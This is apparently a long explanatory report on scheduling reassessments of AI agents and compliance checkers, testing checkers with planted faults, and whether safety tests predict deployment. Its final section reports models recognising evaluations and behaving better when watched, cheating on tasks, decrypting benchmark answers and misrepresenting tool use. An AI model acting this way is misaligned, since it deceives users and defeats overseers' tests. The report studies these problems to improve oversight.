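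The retailer can estimate λ from its own records. If it assesses the agent every T days and a share p of the assessments find a material change, λ is roughly −ln(1 − p)/T. For example, if four of eight monthly assessments found one, changes would be occurring about every 43 days on average. Eight assessments are a small sample, but the data would at least come from the retailer's own agent. Keller also gives a minimax solution for when the probability of failure is unknown, which is the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost.

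Harm is harder to estimate than drift, especially when it depends on rare disasters. Raising h from $2,000 to $200,000 a day would cut the best interval from 44 days to about three and a half. Two experts whose estimates of harm differed by a factor of 100 could therefore both use the formula correctly and recommend very different schedules.

The formula also assumes that harm grows steadily until someone notices the drift. This assumption fits a faulty refund rule, which loses a little money every day, but it fits a data leak much less well. If an attacker could copy the whole customer database within an hour of a change, finding the change the next day would be hardly better than finding it the next month. The retailer should require approval before changes like this take effect.

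### Faults that the check cannot see

The discussion so far has assumed perfect checks. Suppose instead that each check has a probability d of detecting an existing fault, regardless of earlier results. On average, the first check comes T/2 after the fault appears, and (1 − d)/d checks miss it. Each miss adds another interval T, so the average time to discovery is T(1/d − 1/2). Weekly checks with a 50% chance of detecting a fault would take an average of 10.5 days to find it, compared with 3.5 days for perfect checks. Checking twice as often would halve the delay.

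Kaio and Osaki show that unreliability also changes how checks should be spaced. An unreliable check that finds nothing may have missed a fault, so the next check should come sooner than it would after a perfect one. In one of their examples, in which each check misses 10% of faults and never raises a false alarm, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and later checks follow every 13.4 units.

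Repeating a check more often does not help find a fault that the check misses for the same reason every time. If the new model is easier to trick, the retailer could check the agent's settings every hour and get 24 passes a day without learning about that weakness.

Assume, for example, that 70% of material changes are visible in the settings and that only a skilled assessor can find the other 30%. Changes still occur every 60 days on average.

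| Settings check | In-depth assessment | Share of time out of the assessed state |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Yearly | 56% |
| Hourly | Yearly | 54% |
| Weekly | Every 90 days | 23% |

Bringing the assessor back sooner gains the retailer 33 percentage points. Running the program 168 times as often gains about two, because almost all of the remaining drift is of a kind the program cannot detect.

The program is still worth having because it leaves the assessor with fewer faults to find. If each run costs $50, the best interval between $20,000 assessments rises from 44 days to about 71, and the retailer's total cost falls from $1,037 a day to about $670. This is a good reason to combine the two methods, though the size of the saving depends on the assumption that the program catches 70% of faults. A company could easily overestimate that figure if it had never looked for the faults its program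 misses.

Some checks also have to wait for evidence. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that the correct answers needed to judge a deployed system are often late, expensive or unavailable. If the retailer discovers wrong refunds only when its accountants review payments at the end of the month, measuring refund accuracy daily would give it no new information before then. Some effects emerge only over long periods, so no single check will reveal them.

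In-depth assessments also take time, although the formula treats them as instant. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came out months after the date the reports described. If the retailer's assessor took three weeks, an agent that changed every 60 days on average would have about a 30% chance of changing during the assessment. More advanced methods can allow for this. For instance, *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* shows how to calculate schedules for tests that take time and can give wrong results.

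### What current rules require

AI laws and codes set much longer intervals than 44 days, although these intervals often apply to paperwork or company procedures rather than tests of a live system. The most detailed requirements are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced of these models.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets separate intervals for assessing a company's procedures and its models. At least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, a company must assess whether its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages severe risks, is adequate and whether staff have followed it. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on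 a full risk assessment. It can reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate.

Both deadlines are upper limits, and the company must update the assessment sooner if there is evidence that a model's risks may no longer be acceptable. Examples include new tools, further training, serious incidents and better test methods. If the company deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The six-month deadline therefore matters most for changes that the company did not make on purpose or did not recognise as material.

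A company can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved reference model, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last update. The third exception avoids pointless work when the company is right that nothing has changed, but it weakens this backstop because a company that failed to notice a change might skip the assessment that would have revealed it.

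The code is voluntary, but it affects most of the leading companies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to review and update their safety frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. They must also publish a report before releasing or modifying such a model. According to Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. The three-month limit applies to the summary, so it does not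 necessarily require new tests each time.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers replaced much of the act's text with language similar to California's, so companies may well face similar intervals in both states.

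The Cloud Security Alliance's industry guidance, *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers*, also recommends an assessment at least once a year, as well as after significant changes. It tells companies to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, when designing these assessments.

The companies' own frameworks schedule some checks by date and others by event. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's framework required the company to revisit and re-approve its safeguards at least once a year, while OpenAI's tied automated tests to the deployment of each model it covered. The frameworks also change. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks dated between April and September 2025, including Google DeepMind's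 third. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU code, so its deadlines apply to all three companies whatever their frameworks require.

The last column of this table shows how rare undetected material changes must be, at each interval, for the subject to be in its assessed state 90% of the time. This calculation assumes only that changes arrive at random and doesn't use costs.

| Source of the interval | What the company repeats | Longest interval | Undetected changes must average no more than one every |
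|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Assessment of its safety framework | 12 months | 4.7 years |
| EU code | Report on its most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions | 2.3 years |
| California's SB 53 | Review of its safety framework | 12 months | 4.7 years |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | 14 months |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidance | Assessment of its AI systems | 12 months | 4.7 years |
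| Anthropic's framework (May 2025) | Re-approval of its safeguards | 12 months | 4.7 years |

Yearly assessments are easiest to defend for a safety framework, because a company might go several years without an unnoticed change in how it makes risk decisions. They are much harder to defend for an AI agent with outside tools and a memory. FedRAMP's three-day limit for automated checks of Class C services would meet the same 90% standard even if material changes came every two weeks, but only for changes the checks could detect.

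None of these intervals seems to come from a calculation of this kind. The EU code comes closest to giving a reason. Each framework assessment has to consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, and each model report has to describe plans for developing the model over the next six months. The deadlines therefore match the planning periods these documents cover. This is sensible, but the code doesn't explain why companies should plan six months ahead rather than three.

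Samwald and colleagues require companies to run lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points that companies can define by time, computing power, number of users or other measures. The companies' frameworks must describe and justify these trigger points. A company could justify them by stating its assumed rate of change, the cost of each test and the harm it expects from a delay, so that the AI Office could challenge each figure.

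The code should also help replace some of the assumptions with data, because every updated model report must include a dated changelog that explains what changed and why. After a few years, the AI Office could count how often companies reported material changes to models already on the market. The count would give a minimum for λ, since it would leave out changes the companies missed.

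## How to test whether a configuration checker is right

A settings check that catches 70% of material changes can save the retailer a good deal of money, but the retailer needs evidence for that figure. The checker's reports can't provide it, because a checker that misses every violation shows the same clean dashboard as one with no violations to find. FedRAMP requires assessors to examine the checks themselves, which means finding out how often and in what ways they go wrong.

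### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example at the retailer | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker does not cover the asset | Nobody labelled a copy of the order database, so the checker skips it | Compare the checker's list of assets with a list from another source |
| It misses a violation | The checker looks for one firewall line that admits every internet address, but an engineer has added two lines that admit half each | Plant known violations and count how many it reports |
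| It raises a false alarm | A web server is restarting, and the checker reports weak encryption because it gets no answer | Run it on systems known to comply, and investigate a random sample of its alarms |
| Its rule does not capture the risk | The firewall admits only the retailer's own network, as the rule demands, but that network includes the shops' guest Wi-Fi | Have a tester attack a system that passes every check |

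A checker can find every problem its model covers and still miss others. *CloudLens* (2024) reports a trial of a checker for Amazon's cloud on 31 attack scenarios in which badly set permissions could let an intruder gain more access. The checker found all 19 scenarios that its model of the cloud covered and none of the other 12. Its detection rate was therefore 100% for the scenarios it covered but 61% overall, and a company deciding whether to rely on it needs the overall figure.

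To measure coverage, the retailer needs a list of assets that doesn't come from the checker. The cloud provider's bill is a good one, since the provider charges for a database whether or not anyone has labelled it. If the bill shows 50 databases and the checker reports on 46, someone should look for the other four.

Some false alarms are easy to prevent. *Clouditor*, by Stephanow and Banse, describes a set of tools from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC for repeatedly testing cloud services. It warns that a test of a web server's encryption may fail only because the server is unreachable, and recommends also testing preconditions such as reachability. The checker could then report "unknown" instead of a violation.

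A rule that doesn't capture the risk is harder to deal with, because the program may be working as designed. Security standards are usually too general for software to check directly, so someone has to choose measurable properties to stand in for each requirement. *A Continuous Risk Assessment Methodology for Cloud Infrastructures* (2022) says a central challenge is deciding whether a set of measurements is enough to prove that a service meets a requirement. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) finds that researchers have catalogued many security metrics but paid little attention to how to derive them for certification. Planting more faults won't help if the people planting them use the same rule to decide what counts as a fault. If a tester in one of the retailer's shops reaches the order database over the guest Wi-Fi, the retailer has to change the rule.

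### Planting known faults

Clouditor includes a way to measure how often a checker is wrong. A simulator deliberately breaks a requirement, for example by exposing a private interface to the internet. The checker runs its usual tests, and an evaluator compares its reports with what the simulator broke and when, to determine which reports are right. Experimenters can treat the results as a sample and estimate how the checker would perform in general.

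Stephanow and Banse (2017) used this approach in *Evaluating the performance of continuous test-based cloud service certification* to compare tests, and configurations of the same test, for requirements on security, reliability and availability. They also give a commercial reason for measuring accuracy: customers lose trust in inaccurate tests, and cloud providers may dispute the results.

The Clouditor simulator does its work before the checker goes into productive use, for instance in a staging environment, which is a rehearsal copy of the service. This is the safest place to break things. But a trial in staging can't show that the live checker has since lost its login, or that nobody connected it to the new cloud account. The retailer could adapt the method to its live service as follows:

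1. List the ways in which someone could break the rule, including odd ones such as the two half-internet firewall lines.
2. Create decoy databases in the live account, filled with invented customers and cut off from real systems. Set some of them up as a hurried engineer might, without labels.
3. Have a program choose a violation, a decoy and a starting time at random, and record them in a log that the checker's operators cannot see.
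4. Let the checker run on its normal schedule, with other decoys left correctly configured for comparison.
5. Remove the violation after a fixed time, and see whether the checker records the repair.
6. Compare the log with the checker's reports, and count the violations it found, the ones it missed and the alarms it raised on sound decoys.

Choosing the faults at random matters because an engineer who picks them by hand will tend to pick ones that come easily to mind, and the checker's designers probably thought of those too. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of planting faults in the cloud platform OpenStack, points out that a crash at start-up is easier to detect than gradual data corruption. A trial made up of crashes would therefore overstate how well any checker works.

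The score also depends on how long each fault lasts, since even a perfect weekly check will miss most faults that last only two days. The retailer should therefore also plant faults that last longer than a week, to distinguish errors in the checker's rules from gaps in its schedule.

For some requirements, a test has to check how accurately the checker measures the length of each violation, as well as count hits and misses. Stephanow and Banse give the example of a rule that a company must fix critical vulnerabilities within eight hours on average. A checker that runs every three hours will record a seven-hour repair as either six hours or nine. These errors tend to cancel out over many repairs, but the checker may never detect a vulnerability that lasts less than three hours.

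A company might also try to fool the checker. *Continuous Test-Based Certification of Cloud Services* (Stephanow-Gierach, 2018) models a cloud provider that only pretends to comply, and proposes countermeasures. A provider that knows the test runs at midnight could close a forbidden port at 11:55 pm and reopen it ten minutes later. Clouditor can start each test at a random moment within a set window, which would make this trick much harder.

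### How many faults to plant

Suppose the retailer plants 60 faults and the checker finds them all. This doesn't prove the checker never misses. If it misses a share *m* of all faults, its chance of finding *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of finding all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a perfect score would be surprising unless the true miss rate were below 5%.

If the checker misses none of *n* faults, the retailer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05 for *m*, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The retailer therefore needs 60 faults with no misses to support a claim that the miss rate is under 5%, and about 300 to support a claim that it is under 1%.

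If the checker misses any faults, the retailer has to plant more of them to support the claim that it misses under 5%. It would need 93 faults with one miss and 124 with two. The retailer should choose the number in advance and count every miss. If it started again from zero after each miss, even a poor checker would eventually catch 60 faults in a row. Starting again is reasonable after engineers have repaired the checker, but only with new faults, because the engineers have seen the old ones.

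The calculation is valid only if the faults are a random sample of the kinds the retailer cares about. Opening the same port on the same database 60 times counts as one test, because a program that follows fixed rules will give the same answer every time. If the retailer plants 20 firewall faults, 20 excessive permissions and 20 missing logs, a perfect score supports the claim that the checker misses under 5% of faults in this mixture, but only under 14% of each kind.

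### Why most alarms can be false

Because harmful changes are rare, a checker can detect nearly all of them and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose engineers make 10,000 changes in a year, of which 50 are harmful. A checker that detects 94% of the harmful changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest would produce 47 correct alarms and about 100 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
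|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Harmless changes | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |

Only about a third of the alarms are real. Staff who notice this may start to dismiss alarms, and the company would then catch fewer than 94% of harmful changes. The absence of an alarm is still reassuring, because it lowers the chance that a change is harmful from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,300.

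The share of alarms that are real is called precision. With *b* for the share of changes that are harmful, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Precision therefore depends on how common harmful changes are in the system, as well as on the checker. If a developer tests this checker on 50 harmful changes and 50 harmless ones, it will probably find 47 of the harmful ones and raise no more than one false alarm, for a precision of about 99%. On the retailer's 10,000 changes, the same checker's precision would fall to 32%. A buyer should ask a vendor for the detection and false-alarm rates separately, then calculate precision using its own estimate of how common harmful changes are.

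At these rates, reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching the last few harmful changes. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, and more than 80% of alarms would be real. Catching every harmful change, with the false-alarm rate still at 1%, would raise precision by only about one percentage point. The three extra catches might still matter more than the reduction in false alarms if one of them prevented a theft.

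By the 3/*n* rule, the checker would have to process about 3,000 harmless changes without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate of "under 0.1%". The retailer can easily get these by replaying old changes that reviewers have already found harmless.

In a live system without planted faults, staff can measure precision by investigating alarms, but they can't count the faults that nobody noticed. They can estimate that number with a second, independent search. Suppose the checker finds 40 real faults, a penetration tester finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The checker found 24 of the tester's 30, or 80%, so if its 40 are also 80% of all faults, there are about 50. The two searches found 46 between them, which leaves about four that neither found. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same faults.

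### Who decided what was harmful

Published detection rates depend on who chose the faults and who labelled them. *tfdrift* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents a tool that compares live cloud resources with their infrastructure-as-code files and ranks each difference as critical, high, medium or low. It reports that showing staff only the top two ranks cut alerts by 73% while keeping 94% of security-relevant changes, in an evaluation across more than 150 workspaces (separately managed groups of resources).

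Bhagvanthakur introduced all 62 changes in sandbox workspaces. Of these, 34 came from automatic scaling, 11 were operational, 9 were to labels and similar metadata, and only 8 affected security. The tool kept 7 of those 8, which is 87.5%, not 94%. Bhagvanthakur cautions that so few security changes give only a rough indication. A tool that caught just 53% of such changes would do at least this well in one trial out of 20. If the true rate were 87.5%, a company with 50 harmful changes a year would miss about six, compared with three at 94%.

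Two engineers independently labelled all 62 changes, which is better than letting the tool's author decide alone. The tool agreed with their labels 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the rank, but the paper doesn't report how often the engineers agreed with each other. If they often disagreed about what was critical, the tool's agreement with them would be weaker evidence that it is right. The test would be stronger if someone who had never seen the tool's rules planted the changes.

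The 73% reduction also depends on the mix of planted changes. More than two thirds of them were automatic scaling or metadata edits, which the tool is designed to rank low or ignore. A company whose engineers often edit firewalls by hand would see a smaller reduction.

At first, the tool could scan only 20% of the workspaces in the trial because the files that define their variables were missing. A fix raised this to 85%. A plain comparison with no ranking found all 62 planted changes, so those changes were evidently in workspaces the tool could read. If a company's harmful changes were spread evenly over all its workspaces, a tool that read 85% of the workspaces and kept 87.5% of the harmful changes in them would catch about 74% of all harmful changes.

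The tool ranked only one security change too low. It detected a change to a Lambda function's runtime, the software environment in which Amazon's cloud runs a small program, but its rules rated the change as medium.

### When the checker's own tools fail

A checker relies on other software to read logs and settings, and that software can be wrong. *RIVA* gives the example of a tool that tests whether a server is reachable by contacting its recorded address. If that address now belongs to another device, the tool reports that the server is healthy, and nothing in its output suggests an error.

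RIVA requires more than one kind of evidence, much as FedRAMP does for firewalls. One AI agent decides which property to verify, and another devises and runs the checks. The first agent may reach a conclusion only after a set number of different checks.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that plants faults in cloud applications for an agent to detect, locate or explain. In some runs, they made either the log-reading tool or the performance-metrics tool return an empty answer. They compared RIVA with a standard single agent and ran each task five times.

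| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers emphasise that with a broken tool, RIVA succeeded 50.0% of the time on average, against 27.3% for the single agent. But the single agent succeeded only 28.0% of the time when every tool worked, so breaking one barely hurt it. RIVA with two checks did better with broken tools than with working ones, so chance or some quirk of the tasks probably affected the results. RIVA had most of its advantage even when all the tools worked, and the researchers attribute much of this to dividing the work between two agents. The trial is good evidence for RIVA's design as a whole, but it does little to show that cross-checking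 protects against faulty tools.

An empty answer is also a fairly obvious failure, and a tool that returned last week's settings as if they were current would be a harder test. The tasks involved diagnosing faults in general rather than comparing a system with its approved configuration. The agents used gpt-oss:120b, an open model from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.

The zeros in the last row occurred because AIOpsLab didn't offer three different ways to check the same property, so the agents kept looking for a third until they ran out of steps. The researchers suggest that RIVA could instead report a conclusion with less confidence. A company that requires several independent checks needs to make sure that they exist and are independent. Two programs that log in with the same password, for example, aren't independent, because both will fail when it expires.

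### Audits of US federal monitoring data

The US government has run automated checks on a large scale for more than a decade. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, set up in 2012, gives agencies tools that list the devices on their networks, compare the settings with benchmarks and send the results to dashboards. *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, puts the programme's cost at around $10 billion through 2031.

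Of the 23 agencies that GAO surveyed, 22 agreed that the programme had helped to reduce their exposure to insecure settings and known vulnerabilities. Yet 20 reported problems with data quality or with combining data from different sources, and 16 had problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Seven had to correct data by hand for their yearly security reports. Three of these did so every time, and the other four between 20% and 50% of the time. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set milestones for fixing the data, and still listed this recommendation as open in May 2026.

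An earlier audit, GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020), examined the tools more closely at three agencies. In one agency's computing environment, about 40% of devices had at least two identifiers. If each of those had exactly two, 1,000 devices would appear as 1,400, and the dashboard could count one fault twice. The tools at all three agencies recorded when they first detected a vulnerability but not when anyone fixed it, so staff could waste time on problems that no longer existed.

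The same audit found gaps in coverage. The Federal Aviation Administration compared settings with federal benchmarks for only 14 of its 19 operating systems. At the Indian Health Service, the licence for a scanning tool had lapsed, so for some months the agency could not update the tool to recognise new vulnerabilities. None of the three agencies used its dashboard to make security decisions, mainly because the data were poor. The Department of Homeland Security's own dashboard also had poor data, with less than half of the required information on network assets as of March 2020, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security CDM dashboard lacks key data, IG report finds*.

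GAO warns that its findings from three agencies don't represent the whole government, and some of the faults are now old. The 2025 figures come from survey answers, not tests. None of these audits planted faults, so they can't show how many violations the tools miss. They do show that a costly, well-established programme can have trouble with a task as basic as counting its devices. Nobody should rely on a new checker's pass rate until its coverage has been demonstrated.

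Who does the checking can matter as much as the software. In VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs' continuous monitoring self-assessments were done by people who were not independent of the systems they supported. The department also has an independent group, but it could assess only a small portion of the systems due for authorisation in a given year.

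The department rejected the recommendations, arguing that NIST doesn't require an independent evaluation of every control before a system is authorised. The firm agreed that the department could concentrate on the riskiest systems, but said it had seen no evidence that the independent group did so. The department also argued that some of the recommendations didn't fully reflect the current state of its programme. That is hard to judge from the audit, because its fieldwork ended on 30 October 2025 and it wasn't published until July 2026. Planted faults might suit a group this short of staff, since a few dozen faults could test the self-assessments of many systems without the group having to redo those assessments.

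### AI systems as auditors

Companies increasingly use AI models as checkers, for example by having an agent read new code and block it if it finds a flaw. An AI checker can make the same four kinds of error as any other checker, but its answers may also vary from run to run, and switching to a new model can abruptly change its error rates.

Researchers test AI judges with planted faults too. *CIPHER* (2026) uses a model to look for cryptographic flaws in code, and first tests it on programs known to be secure or vulnerable. The judge should report no flaws in the secure programs, and should name the right flaw and point to the right lines in the vulnerable ones, so that a judge that flags code for the wrong reason doesn't pass. The researchers rewrite the judge's instructions when it makes systematic errors, but they would then need fresh examples to measure the revised judge fairly. They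 also recommend that experts regularly review a sample of its verdicts.

*EnvOS* (2026) adds near-misses, which are cases that are almost right. Before using a program to score AI agents that operate computers, the researchers test it with these cases, along with corrupted records and valid examples. They also write down what passing each kind of check does not prove. The retailer could test an AI auditor of its firewalls the same way, by showing it a rule that admits a single outside partner, which is allowed, and one that admits the partner's entire internet provider, which is not.

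All this evidence is about one version of the auditor. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop companies from relying on old evidence after the auditor has changed. The proposed software stores each test result with a fingerprint of the conditions that produced it, including the model, the prompt and the code under review. A separate policy file sets the standard the auditor has to meet. When the conditions or the policy change, the software recalculates whether the company may still rely on the auditor.

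The researchers tried this on RepoAudit, an AI agent that looks for bugs in code. They ran it on one small set of Python programs, 40 times each with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. When they told the software that the model had changed, it set aside the old model's results and returned "inconclusive" until it had results for the new one. The company's policy determines whether to block new code in the meantime or allow it as a recorded exception. A stricter policy changed a pass to a fail without any new tests.

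Recalculating one verdict took at most 1.1 milliseconds, and updating 1,000 took at most 1.62 seconds, within the researchers' five-second limit. These times cover only recalculation from stored results, and collecting new evidence takes much longer. Lupo and colleagues did not measure whether RepoAudit finds the bugs it should, so a company could quickly get a verdict based on a poor test. If an auditor found all of 40 different planted bugs, that would only support a miss rate of "under about 7%". Forty runs on the same few programs would support much less, because they mainly show whether the auditor is consistent.

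The fingerprint also has to change when the auditor's model changes. Lupo and colleagues recognise that a provider can replace a model without changing its name. The old results might then still appear to apply. The retailer could reduce this risk by running the near-tie test on the auditor's model every hour and treating an alarm as a change of model. After an alarm, the auditor's verdict would be inconclusive until the auditor passed a test with a new set of planted faults.

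## Whether safety tests predict behaviour in deployment

A planted fault can show whether a checker finds a known problem. Testing an AI model for safety is harder because the test must predict how the model will treat people the tester has never met. In March, none of the assessor's 400 messages got the retailer's agent to disclose another customer's order. Even if the test was accurate and nothing has changed since, the agent could still disclose orders in real use.

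A model may behave differently in deployment than in safety tests, partly because real customers don't write the same things as testers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that testers often choose prompts for being difficult or likely to cause failures. Such prompts show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. The tools used in testing can also differ from the real ones. A tester might connect an agent to a dummy refund service that always answers at once, while the real service sometimes fails, and models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

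### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 full records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of conventional test, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, seemed to give away most of the tests.

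Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell, but not how often it considers the question while working. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test 1.2% to 26.8% of the time, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of the time in real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would oversee or grade its work in 62% to 76% of the same tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

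Counts of how often models believe they are being tested are probably too low when they are based on the models' written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. When the researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was in a test but did not say so.

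Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to score its models. cheema (2026) reports the company's latest figures in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission, because readers can't tell whether the audits made Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous than it is.

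Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were in a safety test.

### What recognition does to the results

A test score can be meaningless if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and then decrypted the answers.

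Telling a model that it is being tested can make it look more honest than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and used a single task, so the results may not hold elsewhere. If they do, a tester who made the purpose of a test obvious could underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

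A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. It compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

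These results concern different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But because they differ, the retailer can't correct for models recognising tests by adding a standard safety margin to its results. Experts can also disagree about how to interpret a good result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have realised that they were being tested. More tests of the same kind are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

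### Predicting a rate and then measuring it

A more direct way to check a test is to use it to predict how often a model will misbehave, release the model, and count. Williams and colleagues have developed a method for this, called deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
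3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the prediction.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The prompts in simulated deployments come from real users, so they represent recent use and contain few signs of a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

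The retailer could use the method before moving from version A to version B. Suppose it replays 1,000 old conversations about returns, and 4 of version B's answers contradict company policy. In the first 1,000 real conversations after the switch, it finds 12 such answers. If the true error rates were the same, 12 or more of the 16 errors would fall in the real conversations about 4% of the time. The increase is therefore a warning, but it could still be due to chance. With ten times as many conversations, an increase from 40 errors to 120 would leave almost no doubt that the replay had predicted too few errors.

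### Predicted and observed rates

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed their predicted rates for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real ones, but used a method they had updated after the model's release. They made their predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

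The typical prediction was fairly close. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 6.7 or 15 in 100,000. Across all 60 predictions, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so any method that separated the common kinds from the rare ones would also have a high correlation.

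The researchers ran a fairer test by comparing the method with two simpler ones: using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had previously made models misbehave, and assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

| Question | Result for deployment simulation |
|---|---|
| If a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, did the method predict whether it would rise or fall? | Yes in 92% of cases, against 54% for difficult prompts |
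| Was its estimate for GPT-5.4 better than one based on difficult prompts? | Yes for 6 of 9 kinds of misbehaviour |
| Was its estimate for GPT-5.4 better than assuming no change? | Yes for 11 of 20 |
| The same, for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Yes for 8 of 11 |
| The same, for rates that changed by less | Yes for 3 of 9 |

Deployment simulation clearly predicted the direction of large changes better than difficult prompts did. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, which takes almost no extra work once a company is measuring its current model. Among the rates that changed most, the simulation did better in 8 of 11 comparisons, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 11% of the time. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

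The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the researchers later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error seems to come from differences between the simulation and the live service, since it also appeared when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The cause may therefore be fixable, but a company relying on the predictions at release could not have known that this one was so inaccurate.

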